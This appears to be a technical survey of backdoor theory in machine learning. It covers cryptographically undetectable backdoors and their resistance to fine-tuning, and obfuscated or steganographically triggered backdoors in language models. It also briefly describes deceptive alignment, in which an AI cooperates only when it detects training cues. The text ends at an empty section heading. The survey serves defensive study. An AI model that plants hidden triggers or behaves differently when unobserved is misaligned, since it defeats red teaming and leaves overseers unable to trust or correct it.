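# Formal games of backdoor defense, and removing hidden behaviors without detecting them

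## What a backdoor is and what a defender can try to do about it

A backdoor is a change to a machine learning model that alters its output on certain rare inputs and leaves it almost unchanged elsewhere. These inputs are called triggers. The attacker can find or make triggers, but the model appears to work normally to everyone else. Researchers have built and countered such attacks experimentally for about a decade, and neither attackers nor defenders have gained a lasting lead. Since 2022, a smaller group of theorists has tried to prove what a defender can and cannot achieve.

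The danger is greatest when one party trains a model and another relies on it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the US Internal Revenue Service wants a model to screen tax filings for fraud but lacks the expertise to build one, so it buys one from a firm named Eve. Human auditors examine the filings the model flags, and the IRS approves the rest without further review. Eve's model is 90% accurate on filings sampled at random, but it may contain a secret whitelist of people whose filings always pass. Or Eve may have built it so that every filing, however fraudulent, has a slightly altered version that passes. The alteration could be as small as writing "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street". Finding the right alteration requires a secret key, so Eve can charge tax evaders to find it.

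Testing the model's accuracy will not expose either scheme. If the whitelist covers one filing in a million, a test on 10,000 random filings has about a 1% chance of including any of them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) similarly notes that a bank buying a loan classifier would miss misbehavior on rare inputs if it relied on random spot checks. Vafa's lecture slides, *Backdoors in ML* (2026), explain that accuracy guarantees only average-case behavior, not worst-case behavior.

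In symbols, let f be the honest model, f* the backdoored one, and D the distribution of ordinary inputs, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs turn up. For the tax office, a draw from D is a filing picked at random from this year's pile. The attacker wants some trigger x* with f*(x*) ≠ f(x*), while keeping the overall disagreement small:

Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

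The trigger rule is the function that decides which inputs are triggers. For the whitelist, it is a lookup of names. For the paid service, it is a check on the filing's exact wording that only Eve knows how to satisfy. With the paid service, every filing is close to a trigger, but ε can still be tiny because people rarely use the right wording by accident.

A broader definition does not require an honest twin. Many different models have good accuracy on the same task, and Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) count any procedure that adversarially picks one of them as a backdoor. This definition covers cases in which nobody can say what the honest model would have been, but it also changes what a defender can hope to recover.

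### Security games

Cryptographers make claims about attack and defense precise by writing them as games. The rules specify the players, the order of moves, what each player knows, and what counts as winning. In a simple game for the tax office, someone secretly tosses a fair coin and gives the office an honestly trained model f if it lands heads or a backdoored model f* if it lands tails. The office must then say which one it received. Blind guessing wins half the time, so we measure a defense by how far its win rate exceeds one half.

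The rules must also specify how much of the model the defender can see. With white-box access, the defender can read the model's full description, including all its weights, while with black-box access it can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The order of moves matters just as much. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) have the trigger chosen at random instead of by the attacker, which gives a game the defender can sometimes win.

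The attacker in such a game is what Christiano and colleagues call "shorthand for a universal quantifier" rather than a particular person or program. To win, the defender needs a single detection strategy that works for every distribution, every honest model and every backdoored model that the rules permit, even though the attacker knows the strategy in advance. This standard is severe, but a weaker one would be worth little, because a defense that stops ten known attacks may fail against an eleventh designed by someone who has read how the defense works. Cryptographers have a similar rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should remain secure when everything about it except the key is public. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, also applies this principle to the attacker by letting the defender know the whole training procedure except the trigger rule.

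A proof that defense is impossible reverses the quantifiers, because it needs only one attacker strategy that defeats every defender of the permitted kind.

### Three goals of defense

Model-level detection means deciding whether a model has a backdoor without being given a particular input to check. In *ArcGen* (2025), a method for finding backdoored networks, the defender uses black-box queries and general knowledge of the training data's distribution to reach a yes-or-no verdict on the model. A tax office that could do this reliably would refuse backdoored models, but some backdoors provably escape every efficient test of this kind.

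Input-level detection means deciding at run time whether a given input is a trigger for a given model. The office keeps Eve's model and checks each filing as it arrives. Christiano and colleagues chose this goal because of the impossibility results for model-level detection.

Mitigation means producing safe answers, or a safe model, from a suspect model. A mitigator may clean the whole model at once or compute one trustworthy answer at a time. For example, *Plato's Form* (2026) proposes a service that cleans language models. The defender must neutralize any backdoor a submitted model may contain and preserve the model's ordinary performance, without knowing the trigger, the malicious output or even the kind of task the backdoor affects.

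With yes/no labels, detecting triggers at the input level is equivalent to knowing the honest label. If the office can tell which filings are triggers, it can get the honest answer by reversing the model's answer on those filings and keeping it on the rest. Conversely, if the office can predict the honest answer, it can detect a trigger by checking whether the model's answer differs. An input-level detector is therefore also a mitigator that works one answer at a time. When there are many possible outputs, as with a language model, half of this equivalence fails, because knowing that an answer is wrong does not tell the defender which answer is right. The defender can still withhold the wrong answer.

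The detector's errors carry over too, and they matter more in an office, where triggers are rare, than in a game where half the cases are triggers. If one filing in a million is a trigger and the detector has a 1% false-alarm rate, reversing the model's answer at every alarm would spoil roughly 10,000 correct answers for each malicious one it fixed. Sending the flagged filings to an auditor would be wiser.

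A defender who can recognize triggers may still be unable to tell whether the model has a backdoor. The defender could run the detector on random inputs until it finds a trigger, but each input is a trigger with probability at most ε, and an attacker can make ε so small that none ever turns up. The tax office, for example, might recognize every trigger that a tax evader submits but not know whether Eve cheated until the first one arrives.

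A defender can mitigate a backdoor without detecting it. The crudest way is to discard Eve's model and train a new one on the office's own data, which removes any backdoor without revealing whether there was one. That would defeat the purpose of buying a model, so Goldwasser and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, require a mitigator to use significantly fewer resources than training from scratch. They credit the idea of mitigation without detection to Or Zamir and compare it to washing one's hands, since soap removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. Mitigation is called oblivious if it never determines whether there was a backdoor. It can aim to produce a canonical model, which is a clean model drawn from a distribution that the defender fixed independently of the suspect model.

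The office cannot always turn a mitigator into a detector by looking for inputs on which the cleaned model and Eve's model differ. Two honestly trained models that each err on 10% of filings can disagree on as many as 20%, so a disagreement does not prove that Eve acted maliciously.

Kaneko adds a further task, which is to reconstruct the trigger rule. Kaneko argues that effective defense requires this, because an attacker who has the rule can make a new trigger for each one the defender blocks. This argument is good against blocklists but too strong as a claim about all defense, since a mitigator can neutralize triggers without learning what they have in common.

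### Terms from learning theory

Whether a defender can predict the honest model's answers depends on how varied the possible honest models are. The usual measure is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules of the form "flag every filing with an income of at least t" has VC dimension 1. Any single income can be flagged or not, depending on t, but no such rule flags the lower of two different incomes without also flagging the higher. The class of all possible rules on forms with n yes/no boxes has VC dimension 2ⁿ, because it can label all 2ⁿ forms in every possible way.

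A class is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a learner can, with high probability, produce a rule with small error from random labeled examples. For the income rules, the learner can set its threshold at the lowest flagged income in its sample. It then errs only on incomes between the true threshold and its own. That band can hold more than 1% of filings only if all m examples fell outside it, which has probability at most 0.99ᵐ, or less than 1% when m = 459. In general, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension divided by the tolerated error.

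That count doesn't measure computing time. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A class can be learnable from few examples even though no efficient algorithm can learn it, and much of the theory of backdoors depends on that gap.

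### Terms from cryptography

Two kinds of object are statistically indistinguishable if no test can reliably tell them apart, whatever its computing power. A fair coin and one that lands heads 50.0001% of the time are nearly indistinguishable in this sense from a single toss, since no test can distinguish them with an advantage of more than one in a million. Computational indistinguishability is weaker because it rules out only efficient tests. Suppose a program stretches a secret random string of 100 bits into 200 bits that look random. An observer with unlimited time could try all 2¹⁰⁰ starting strings and check whether any produces the output, but an efficient observer may be unable to tell the output from a truly random string. The backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues planted in 2022 are hidden in the computational sense, while those in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep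 Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) are hidden in the statistical sense.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, since nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of cryptography assumes they do.

Cryptographers can build digital signatures from any one-way function. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes another. Anyone can use the public key to check that a signature belongs to a message, but producing a valid signature requires the secret key, even for a forger who has seen valid signatures on other messages. A software company signs its updates this way, and a computer installs only updates that pass the check.

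A pseudorandom function is a keyed rule whose outputs no efficient observer without the key can distinguish from coin tosses. One-way functions also make pseudorandom functions possible. Eve could use one to assign a bit to every taxpayer number, and someone who had seen the bits of a thousand taxpayers could still predict the next one barely better than by guessing. No efficient algorithm can learn such functions from examples, because a successful learner could be used to distinguish them from true randomness.

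Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but is hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient observer can tell their obfuscated versions apart. For instance, such an observer, given an obfuscated program that computes (x + 1)², could not tell whether the original squared a sum or added up x² + 2x + 1. Researchers have constructed such obfuscators from well-studied assumptions, though Bogdanov and colleagues judge them far from practical.

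### Crafted and trained models

Eve can write a trigger rule into a model's weights or code herself, which gives a crafted model. She can also run an ordinary training procedure on data in which whitelisted people's filings carry the label "honest", which gives a trained one. Kaneko distinguishes the routes by which the rule can enter, here called installation channels, among them the training labels, the training inputs, the randomness used in training, and the weights. Tampering with the randomness falls between crafting and training. In one of the 2022 constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with its random numbers. Experimenters work with both crafted and trained backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) covers language models backdoored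 by poisoned training data and others backdoored by direct edits to the weights.

The distinction matters because proofs that defense is possible apply to trained models more directly than proofs that it is impossible. A defense that beats every permitted f* also beats those that training produces, provided they meet the conditions of the theorem. An impossibility proof gives an example of a model that somebody could craft, but leaves open whether training would produce one like it. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their own obfuscated construction, although they find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in some looser sense.

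Their interest in backdoors comes from deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate when it picks up cues that it is in training and to stop cooperating when those cues are missing. Such a system resembles a backdoored model, but its triggers come from the training process rather than from an attacker like Eve, and nothing guarantees that they behave like triggers drawn at random. However, a developer that suspects its own model can search the training data and the record of the whole training run, which the tax office never gets from Eve.

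## Backdoors that provably cannot be detected

Researchers used to call a backdoor undetectable if it got past existing detectors, but later detectors often caught such backdoors. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues defined the term precisely and constructed backdoors that meet the definition. They proved that anyone with an efficient detector for these backdoors could also forge digital signatures or solve mathematical problems that most experts consider intractable.

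### The definitions

A backdoor, in their sense, consists of two efficient algorithms. One trains a model f* and also outputs a secret backdoor key. The other, called Activate, takes an ordinary input x and the key, and returns a trigger x* such that

‖x − x*‖ ≤ γ and f*(x*) = −f*(x).

Here the labels are +1 and −1, and γ is a small distance. The key holder can therefore reverse the model's answer by slightly altering the input, and Eve sells this service to tax evaders. In a second version of the definition, for models that output a number between −1 and 1, the key holder can choose which end of the range the output moves to.

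Undetectability is always relative to an honest training algorithm, which they call Train. Training uses random numbers, so running Train on data from D produces a random model f, and running Eve's algorithm produces a random model f*. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every D and every efficient test A, the difference

|Pr[A accepts f] − Pr[A accepts f*]|

is negligible. That means it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n grows. One can think of n as the length of the key. Measuring a model's accuracy is itself an efficient test, so an undetectable f* must be about as accurate as an honest model.

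The definition comes in two main strengths, black-box and white-box undetectability, depending on the kind of access A has to the model. A weaker notion covers a client who sees only averages, such as the overall error rate.

Non-replicability is a separate property that concerns whether seeing triggers helps someone make new ones. Suppose a rival of Eve's sends her filings of his choice, receives a trigger for each, and then tries to make a new one himself. The backdoor is non-replicable if these examples give him at most a negligibly better chance of success than someone who has only the model. The definition allows him some chance of success because many models have adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that the model misclassifies, and people can find these without Eve's help.

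### A backdoor made from signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor that uses a checksum. Eve divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret bit for each. An input is a trigger if, in every group, the parity of the number of non-negative coordinates matches the secret bit. A given input is a trigger by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but Eve can turn any input into a trigger by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group. However, anyone who knows the groups can work out all n secret bits from a single trigger.

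Digital signatures remove this weakness, because checking a signature doesn't reveal how to produce one. The theorem states that if one-way functions exist, then every training procedure has a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. To build it, Eve regards each input as having three parts: the main content w, a single bit y, and a string σ of n bits. She generates a pair of signature keys, keeps the signing key, and puts the public key into the model:

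f*(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and f(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To make a trigger, she sets y to the answer she wants, signs (w, y), and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits. On a tax filing, these could be low-order digits that no human reader would care about.

No efficient black-box test can tell f and f* apart, because such a test could be used to forge signatures. The two models give the same answer unless the input contains a valid signature, so a tester can distinguish them only by submitting one. A forger who has only the public key could therefore build f*, run the tester on it, and copy a valid signature from the tester's queries. The same argument shows that even someone who reads all of f* cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from f, since the only relevant secret, the signing key, is not in the model.

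Non-replicability also follows from the difficulty of forging signatures. If the rival's new trigger contains a valid signature, he has forged one. If it doesn't, the trigger works for some reason unrelated to the key, and Eve's examples were no real help, because he could have generated his own pair of keys, put his public key into the model in place of hers, and made as many practice triggers as he liked. The proof requires "strongly" unforgeable signatures, meaning that nobody can produce even a second signature for a message Eve has already signed. Otherwise the rival could turn one trigger into another by altering its signature.

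The construction works for any classifier because it doesn't depend on f's internals. It runs f alongside the signature check and outputs one of the two results, so Eve doesn't need the training data. The input only has to be long enough to hold a signature.

However, the theorem does not protect the backdoor from a defender who reads the model's code, because the signature check can be found there. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network of depth 4 can carry out the check for one lattice-based signature scheme, so the check would add little to a large network. They suspect that such a network would look more natural, but do not prove that it would escape a white-box test.

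### Persistence under further training

A hidden backdoor can survive if the tax office trains Eve's model a little further on its own filings. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in that weight would affect the loss, a measure of the model's error. The filings will not contain valid signatures, so they will not activate the signature check. If the check ends in a suitable unit, such as one that outputs zero for every negative input, small changes to the check's weights have no effect on the loss, so gradient descent does not change them.

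Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that any neural network of depth d can be converted into one of depth d + 1, larger by only a constant factor, that computes the same function and that gradient descent cannot change, whatever the loss. The conversion places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that outputs their majority vote. Altering any single weight in the copies can change the output of at most one copy, and the other two still determine the majority. The final unit also tolerates a change to any one of its own weights. Every partial derivative of the loss is therefore exactly zero.

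The theorem shows that a few steps of gradient descent will not disable every backdoor, but it is a weaker obstacle for defenders than it may seem. It relies on a final unit that jumps between 0 and 1, and such a unit blocks nearly all gradient information even without the three copies. A client who found that fine-tuning never changed any weights would have good reason to be suspicious, and could look for the redundant copies or train a new network on the old one's outputs.

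### A backdoor hidden in the training randomness

The white-box result covers a more limited family of models but defeats a much better-informed defender. It concerns random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer. The algorithm draws the hidden layer's weights at random and then leaves them alone, fitting only the output layer to the data. Each hidden unit has a vector g, drawn from the standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, and a random offset b. It computes

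φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)),

where ⟨g, x⟩ is the inner product, obtained by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The model's answer is the sign of a weighted sum of these features.

Eve changes only the random draws. She picks a secret vector s and draws each g so that ⟨g, s⟩ is extremely close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 3.5 or −1.5. To trigger the backdoor on an input x, she adds s to it. This shifts the angle inside every cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, and cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, so every feature changes sign. The weighted sum then changes sign too, and the model's answer flips. This works for any output weights, provided the sum wasn't already very close to zero. Eve can therefore let the client fit the output layer by any method, even one designed to resist adversarial examples.

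The doctored vectors lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to s, so cryptographers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". For any constant c, Eve can choose an s of length 2d^(1/2c) with only d^(1/c) nonzero coordinates. With d = 10,000 and c = 2, for example, s has 100 nonzero coordinates and length 20, which puts about 20 layers within each standard deviation. To an observer who doesn't know s, the vectors look like ordinary Gaussian samples. Spectral detectors, which search for directions in which data vary unusually, don't find the layers.

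The proof of undetectability is a reduction, meaning that it converts any successful detector into a way to tell Gaussian vectors from vectors drawn from the pancake distribution. The reduction starts with a batch of vectors that are all of one kind, uses them as the hidden layer of a network, fits the output layer in the honest way, and gives the network to the detector. The result is an honest model if the vectors are Gaussian and one of Eve's models if they are pancakes. A detector that could tell the models apart would therefore also tell the vectors apart. This holds even if the detector sees the training data and the random numbers as well as the weights.

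Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang had already shown that distinguishing such vectors from Gaussian ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points when the grid is described only by long, skewed steps. No efficient algorithm for this is known, even for quantum computers, and much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on there being none. The guarantee is worst-case, because a detector for Eve's models would yield an algorithm that works on every lattice, including the hardest. A sparser key s makes the trigger smaller but weakens the guarantee, because the hidden layers occupy only the coordinates where s is nonzero, which makes the underlying lattice problem smaller and easier.

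This backdoor is highly replicable, because anyone who sees an input and its backdoored version can subtract one from the other to get s, and then use it to flip the answer on any other input. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure admits a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

A more serious objection is that the key may give Eve no advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, point out that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples in these models that are stronger than Eve's. The proof of undetectability still holds.

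### The version for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues give a companion construction, which they call preliminary, for networks whose hidden units are ReLUs, a common type in modern networks that computes max(0, ⟨g, x⟩). Train again draws each g from the standard Gaussian, and the model answers "yes" if the average of the features exceeds a threshold. Eve instead draws each g from a Gaussian whose variance is raised from 1 to 1 + θ, with θ at most 1, along a secret direction ν that has few nonzero coordinates. Adding a multiple λν to an input spreads out the inner products and raises the average feature, so the backdoor can change answers only from "no" to "yes".

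A white-box detector for these models would have to solve the sparse PCA problem, which means detecting the extra variance without knowing its direction. The problem's presumed difficulty rests on the planted clique conjecture. A clique is a set of nodes in a network that are all connected to one another. In a random graph of a million nodes, where each pair is connected with probability one half, the largest clique has fewer than 40 nodes. According to the conjecture, no efficient algorithm can reliably detect a secretly added clique several times that size, as long as it is much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes. Unlike the lattice assumption, which concerns the hardest instances of a problem, this conjecture concerns random ones.

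Here too, the key seems to give Eve little advantage. For inputs of length 1, a step of λ = 2 along ν with θ = 1 raises the average feature from about 0.4 to 1.2. In an honest network, a step of the same length in almost any direction would raise it to about 0.9, and a step 1.4 times as long would raise it to about 1.2.

### Consequences for certification and outsourced training

Many researchers want to certify that a model is robust, meaning that it has no adversarial examples within some distance of ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to this. Suppose a training algorithm always produces robust models but has an undetectable backdoor. Every input to the backdoored model f* then has an adversarial example nearby, while the honestly trained model f has none. An efficient certifier that approved all robust models and no others would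 approve f and reject f*. It would therefore detect the backdoor, so no such certifier can exist. The argument does not rule out a certifier that sometimes fails to approve a robust model.

The argument's scope depends on finding a backdoor for a training algorithm that produces robust models. The signature backdoor can be added to any robust classifier, but it rules out only certifiers that are limited to querying the model, since one that reads the code might spot the signature check. The Fourier-feature backdoor is undetectable even to a certifier that reads the model, but the honest models may not be robust. If someone without the key can find close adversarial examples for Eve's models, the same search must also succeed on honest models, because otherwise its success would reveal the backdoor. A certifier could then correctly reject both kinds.

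A client who outsources training could demand a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and still receive a backdoored model, because Eve tampers only with the random numbers. To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the provider prove it sampled them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Producing such proofs currently takes the provider considerably more work than the training itself. The proofs also help only a client who is buying computing power and can say exactly which algorithm to run, and the tax office came to Eve because it lacked that expertise.

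Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard cryptographic assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", and that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must accept the risk. The impossibility result holds for every classifier when the detector can only submit queries, but for detectors that can read the weights, they proved it only for particular networks with a single hidden layer.

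### What the proofs leave open

Neither white-box construction covers a deep network trained from end to end. Developers usually start from random weights and then train every layer, but the proofs require the random layer to stay as Eve drew it. Goldwasser and colleagues leave to future work whether such a backdoor could survive the training of its own layer. In Quanta Magazine (2023), the MIT researcher Ankur Moitra called the paper thought-provoking and hoped it would be a stepping stone to "deeper and more complicated models".

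Two later results partly achieve this. Bogdanov and colleagues allow any number of layers, but the first must be a frozen random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. Eve picks a secret vector z and draws the matrix so that it maps z almost to zero. The inputs x and x + z then produce nearly the same output, although they differ in every coordinate. The later layers can be trained freely as long as they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. No test, however much computation it uses, can detect the tampering with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the matrix compresses a million input numbers to a hundred, that limit is roughly 1%. The key z is valuable here because, under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without it can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close.

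Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from image classifiers already trained in the ordinary way. They add a sparse signal to the final layers, cover it with random noise, and prove that distinguishing the result from a copy with noise alone is as hard as sparse PCA. The proof does not cover distinguishing it from an ordinarily trained model, so a defender could still reject it by rejecting every model with this kind of noise. They reply that a sound detector should accept the noisy copy, since it gives the same answers as the clean original. But their backdoored models lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, which a client who knew what accuracy to expect might notice.

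All these attackers choose weights or random numbers directly rather than relying on poisoned training data. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoning would produce undetectable backdoors, because spectral methods already find traces of poisoning.

The proofs also do not rule out recognizing triggers as they arrive. With the signature backdoor, a defender who finds the public key in the model's code can catch every trigger by checking each incoming filing for a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe one mitigation, which averages the model's answers over random variations of the input and works if the defender knows roughly how large Eve's alterations can be.

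## Cryptographic backdoors in obfuscated networks and language models

The white-box proofs of 2022 cover only networks with a single hidden layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks trained by any method. It assumes that honest firms obfuscate their networks before releasing them, so a backdoored model only has to resemble an obfuscated network.

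### Why a firm might obfuscate a network

White-box access protects the client but creates risks for the supplier. A rival with the weights could work out how Eve built her model, and researchers have shown that a model's parameters can reveal part of its training data. If Eve trained on real tax filings, releasing the weights could expose the people who filed them. With an obfuscated network, the office can still run and read the complete program, but it is very hard to work out how the program reaches its answers.

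In this procedure, an honest firm trains a network f and converts it into a Boolean circuit, a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates. It then applies indistinguishability obfuscation to the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The final network computes nearly the same function as f, with small errors because the circuit works with rounded numbers. A dishonest firm follows the same steps but adds a backdoor to the circuit just before obfuscating it.

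### How the backdoor stays hidden

The backdoor combines a signature check, like the one from 2022, with a password. Eve treats the high-order bits of the input as its main content w. The low-order bits hold a password p and a string σ. She picks a secret password s and computes t = G(s), where G is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches, say, 100 random bits into 200 bits that look random. The backdoored circuit computes

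f*(w, p, σ) = c if G(p) = t and σ is a valid signature of w, and f(w, p, σ) otherwise,

where c is the output Eve wants. The circuit contains t but not s.

Anyone who read this circuit before obfuscation would notice the comparison with t, but nobody can find it afterwards. Suppose that Eve had instead chosen t as 200 truly random bits. No efficient test could detect the change, because such a test would distinguish G's outputs from random strings. But G has at most 2¹⁰⁰ outputs among the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so a random t is almost certainly not one of them. No password would then satisfy G(p) = t, and f* would compute the same function as f. Indistinguishability obfuscation hides all differences between circuits of equal size that compute the same function, so no efficient test can tell the obfuscated f* from the obfuscated f. Honest firms would therefore have to pad their circuits with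 enough idle gates to match the size of a backdoored circuit.

Kalavasis and colleagues explain why a simpler design would fail. In that design, Eve's backdoor would open for anyone who solves a hard logical puzzle, while honest firms would include a puzzle with no solution. For any particular solvable puzzle, a trivial test with the solution written into it can confirm that a solution exists, even though most experts believe that no efficient algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether it has one. Undetectability requires puzzles that are hard on average, and the pseudorandom generator supplies them.

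The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable. Every trigger contains the same password, so a tax evader who bought one trigger could copy the password but would need a new signature for a different filing.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, and that f's output changes with its input at a bounded rate. For any tolerance ε, Eve can then produce triggers that differ from the original input by at most ε in each coordinate and move the output to within ε of c. The computation she needs grows only polynomially with the size of the circuit.

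The weak point is the comparison with obfuscated models. Goldwasser and colleagues had objected that an earlier obfuscated construction did not look like the output of any natural training algorithm. Kalavasis and colleagues partly concede the point, since they think it unlikely that every training procedure admits a white-box undetectable backdoor. The tax office could refuse obfuscated networks, and it would lose little by doing so today because obfuscation is still far from practical. Refusal would be harder to justify if obfuscation became practical and firms adopted it to protect privacy. Even then, the office could round every number in a filing more coarsely than ε before running the model. This would erase any password, so the office would not need to know whether the model had a backdoor, but it would have to guess how large an ε Eve had chosen.

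### Language models

A language model takes a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. The backdoored language model of Kalavasis and colleagues contains an honest model that answers ordinary prompts and a malicious one that answers prompts carrying a secret code. This gives the attacker more than a backdoored classifier would, because the malicious model can produce any text. White-box undetectability here means that no efficient test, given the complete model, can distinguish the obfuscated combination from an obfuscated version of the honest model alone.

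Text has no low-order digits in which to hide a password, so the construction relies on steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking ones. It assumes one function that alters a prompt to encode a code and another that recovers the code. For instance, choosing between "begin" and "start" can convey one bit, so a 100-bit password would take a hundred such choices. A service that reworded every prompt before passing it to the model would probably destroy such a code.

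This version omits the signature, so it is replicable. Anyone who learns the code and how to hide it can attach the code to other prompts. The circuit is also large because it has to hold two language models, and the honest circuit has to be padded to the same size. Obfuscation then adds far more size.

### Backdoors that nobody can set off

*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns and colleagues, 2024) presents a backdoor construction for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A backdoor is unelicitable if no efficient defender, even with all the weights, can find an input that triggers it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) says that this construction builds cryptographic functions into the weights and is unelicitable for every polynomial-time adversary, but not fully white-box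 undetectable.

Password files work on a similar principle. A server stores a scrambled version of each password, computed with a one-way function. A thief who steals the file cannot efficiently recover a strong password from its scrambled version. Similarly, a defender might find the part of the model that checks for a trigger and still be unable to write a prompt that passes the check, assuming the cryptographic function is hard to reverse.

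The 2022 signature backdoor is also unelicitable, but it is visible in the code. The Fourier-feature backdoor is hidden in the weights but elicitable, because anyone can efficiently fool the model. If honest models never misbehaved in the same way, an undetectable backdoor would also be unelicitable, because finding a trigger would expose it.

For a developer, unelicitability mainly undermines red teaming, in which people or programs search for prompts that make a model produce harmful output. The search would never trigger the hidden behavior, so the developer could not see it or train against it. But a defender who recognized the unusual structure in the weights could reject the model, or try to remove the structure, without learning what it did.

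### Backdoors that unlimited computing power cannot detect

A defender with unlimited computing power could expose any of these backdoors by trying every possible password or signature. The construction of Bogdanov and colleagues is different. Its frozen first layer is a matrix with m rows, and Eve's key is a vector z, with n entries of +1 or −1, that this matrix maps almost to zero.

A defender with unlimited computing power could search all 2ⁿ vectors of this kind and find z, but this would not show that Eve had cheated, because honestly generated matrices have such vectors too. Suppose Eve wants the product of z with each row to be smaller than a fraction κ of its typical size. A given vector meets this condition by chance with probability roughly κᵐ. Since there are 2ⁿ vectors, an honestly generated matrix will usually have some that qualify as long as κ is at least about 2^(−n/m), and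 Eve's advantage is that she knows one.

Her matrices are still not distributed exactly like honest ones, because her procedure favors matrices in proportion to how many qualifying vectors they have. The main technical step in the proof is showing that this number varies little between matrices when m is much smaller than n.

A simple test for the remaining difference adds up the squares of all the entries in the matrix. Each of Eve's rows has almost no component along z, which lowers its expected sum of squares from n to about n − 1. For a matrix that compresses a million inputs to a hundred, this lowers the total by about 100, while the total fluctuates randomly by around 14,000. Even so, this test comes within a logarithmic factor of the √(m/n) limit on all tests.

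They measure the value of the key by a ratio called the backdoor's strength. It compares the smallest distance between two outputs that anyone else can efficiently achieve with the distance that Eve achieves. The strength is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

ignoring smaller factors, where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. In the example above, the numerator is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This result, unlike undetectability, assumes that lattice problems are hard. A defender with unlimited computing power would still be unable to tell whether Eve had cheated, but he could find pairs of inputs whose outputs are as close as hers.

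The theorem applies only if the later layers discard no information. This rules out ordinary ReLUs, which turn every negative number into zero, and the usual final step of a classifier, which compresses many numbers into a few labels. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated their backdoor on a network that turns pictures of clothing into embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate classifier can use. That classifier reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. However, the network's first layer compressed 784 pixels to only 256 numbers. The bound on detection is then about √(256/784), or 0.57, before the logarithmic factor, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing at that size.

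In a second experiment, they planted vectors in matrices with 100 columns and between 10 and 30 rows. The matrices mapped the planted vectors to vectors of length about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best vectors that three search algorithms found were mapped to lengths of 0.03 to 0.13. This implies a strength of around a billion, far more than the theorem guarantees. But an honest matrix of that size would almost certainly contain no vector as good as the planted one, so a defender with unlimited computing power could detect the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail to detect it, but have not proved this.

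The backdoor also gives Eve limited control. She can make the model treat x + z, a filing with every entry off by one, almost exactly like x, but she cannot use z to choose the verdict. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could hide stronger control in the same way.

### Attacks on trained image classifiers

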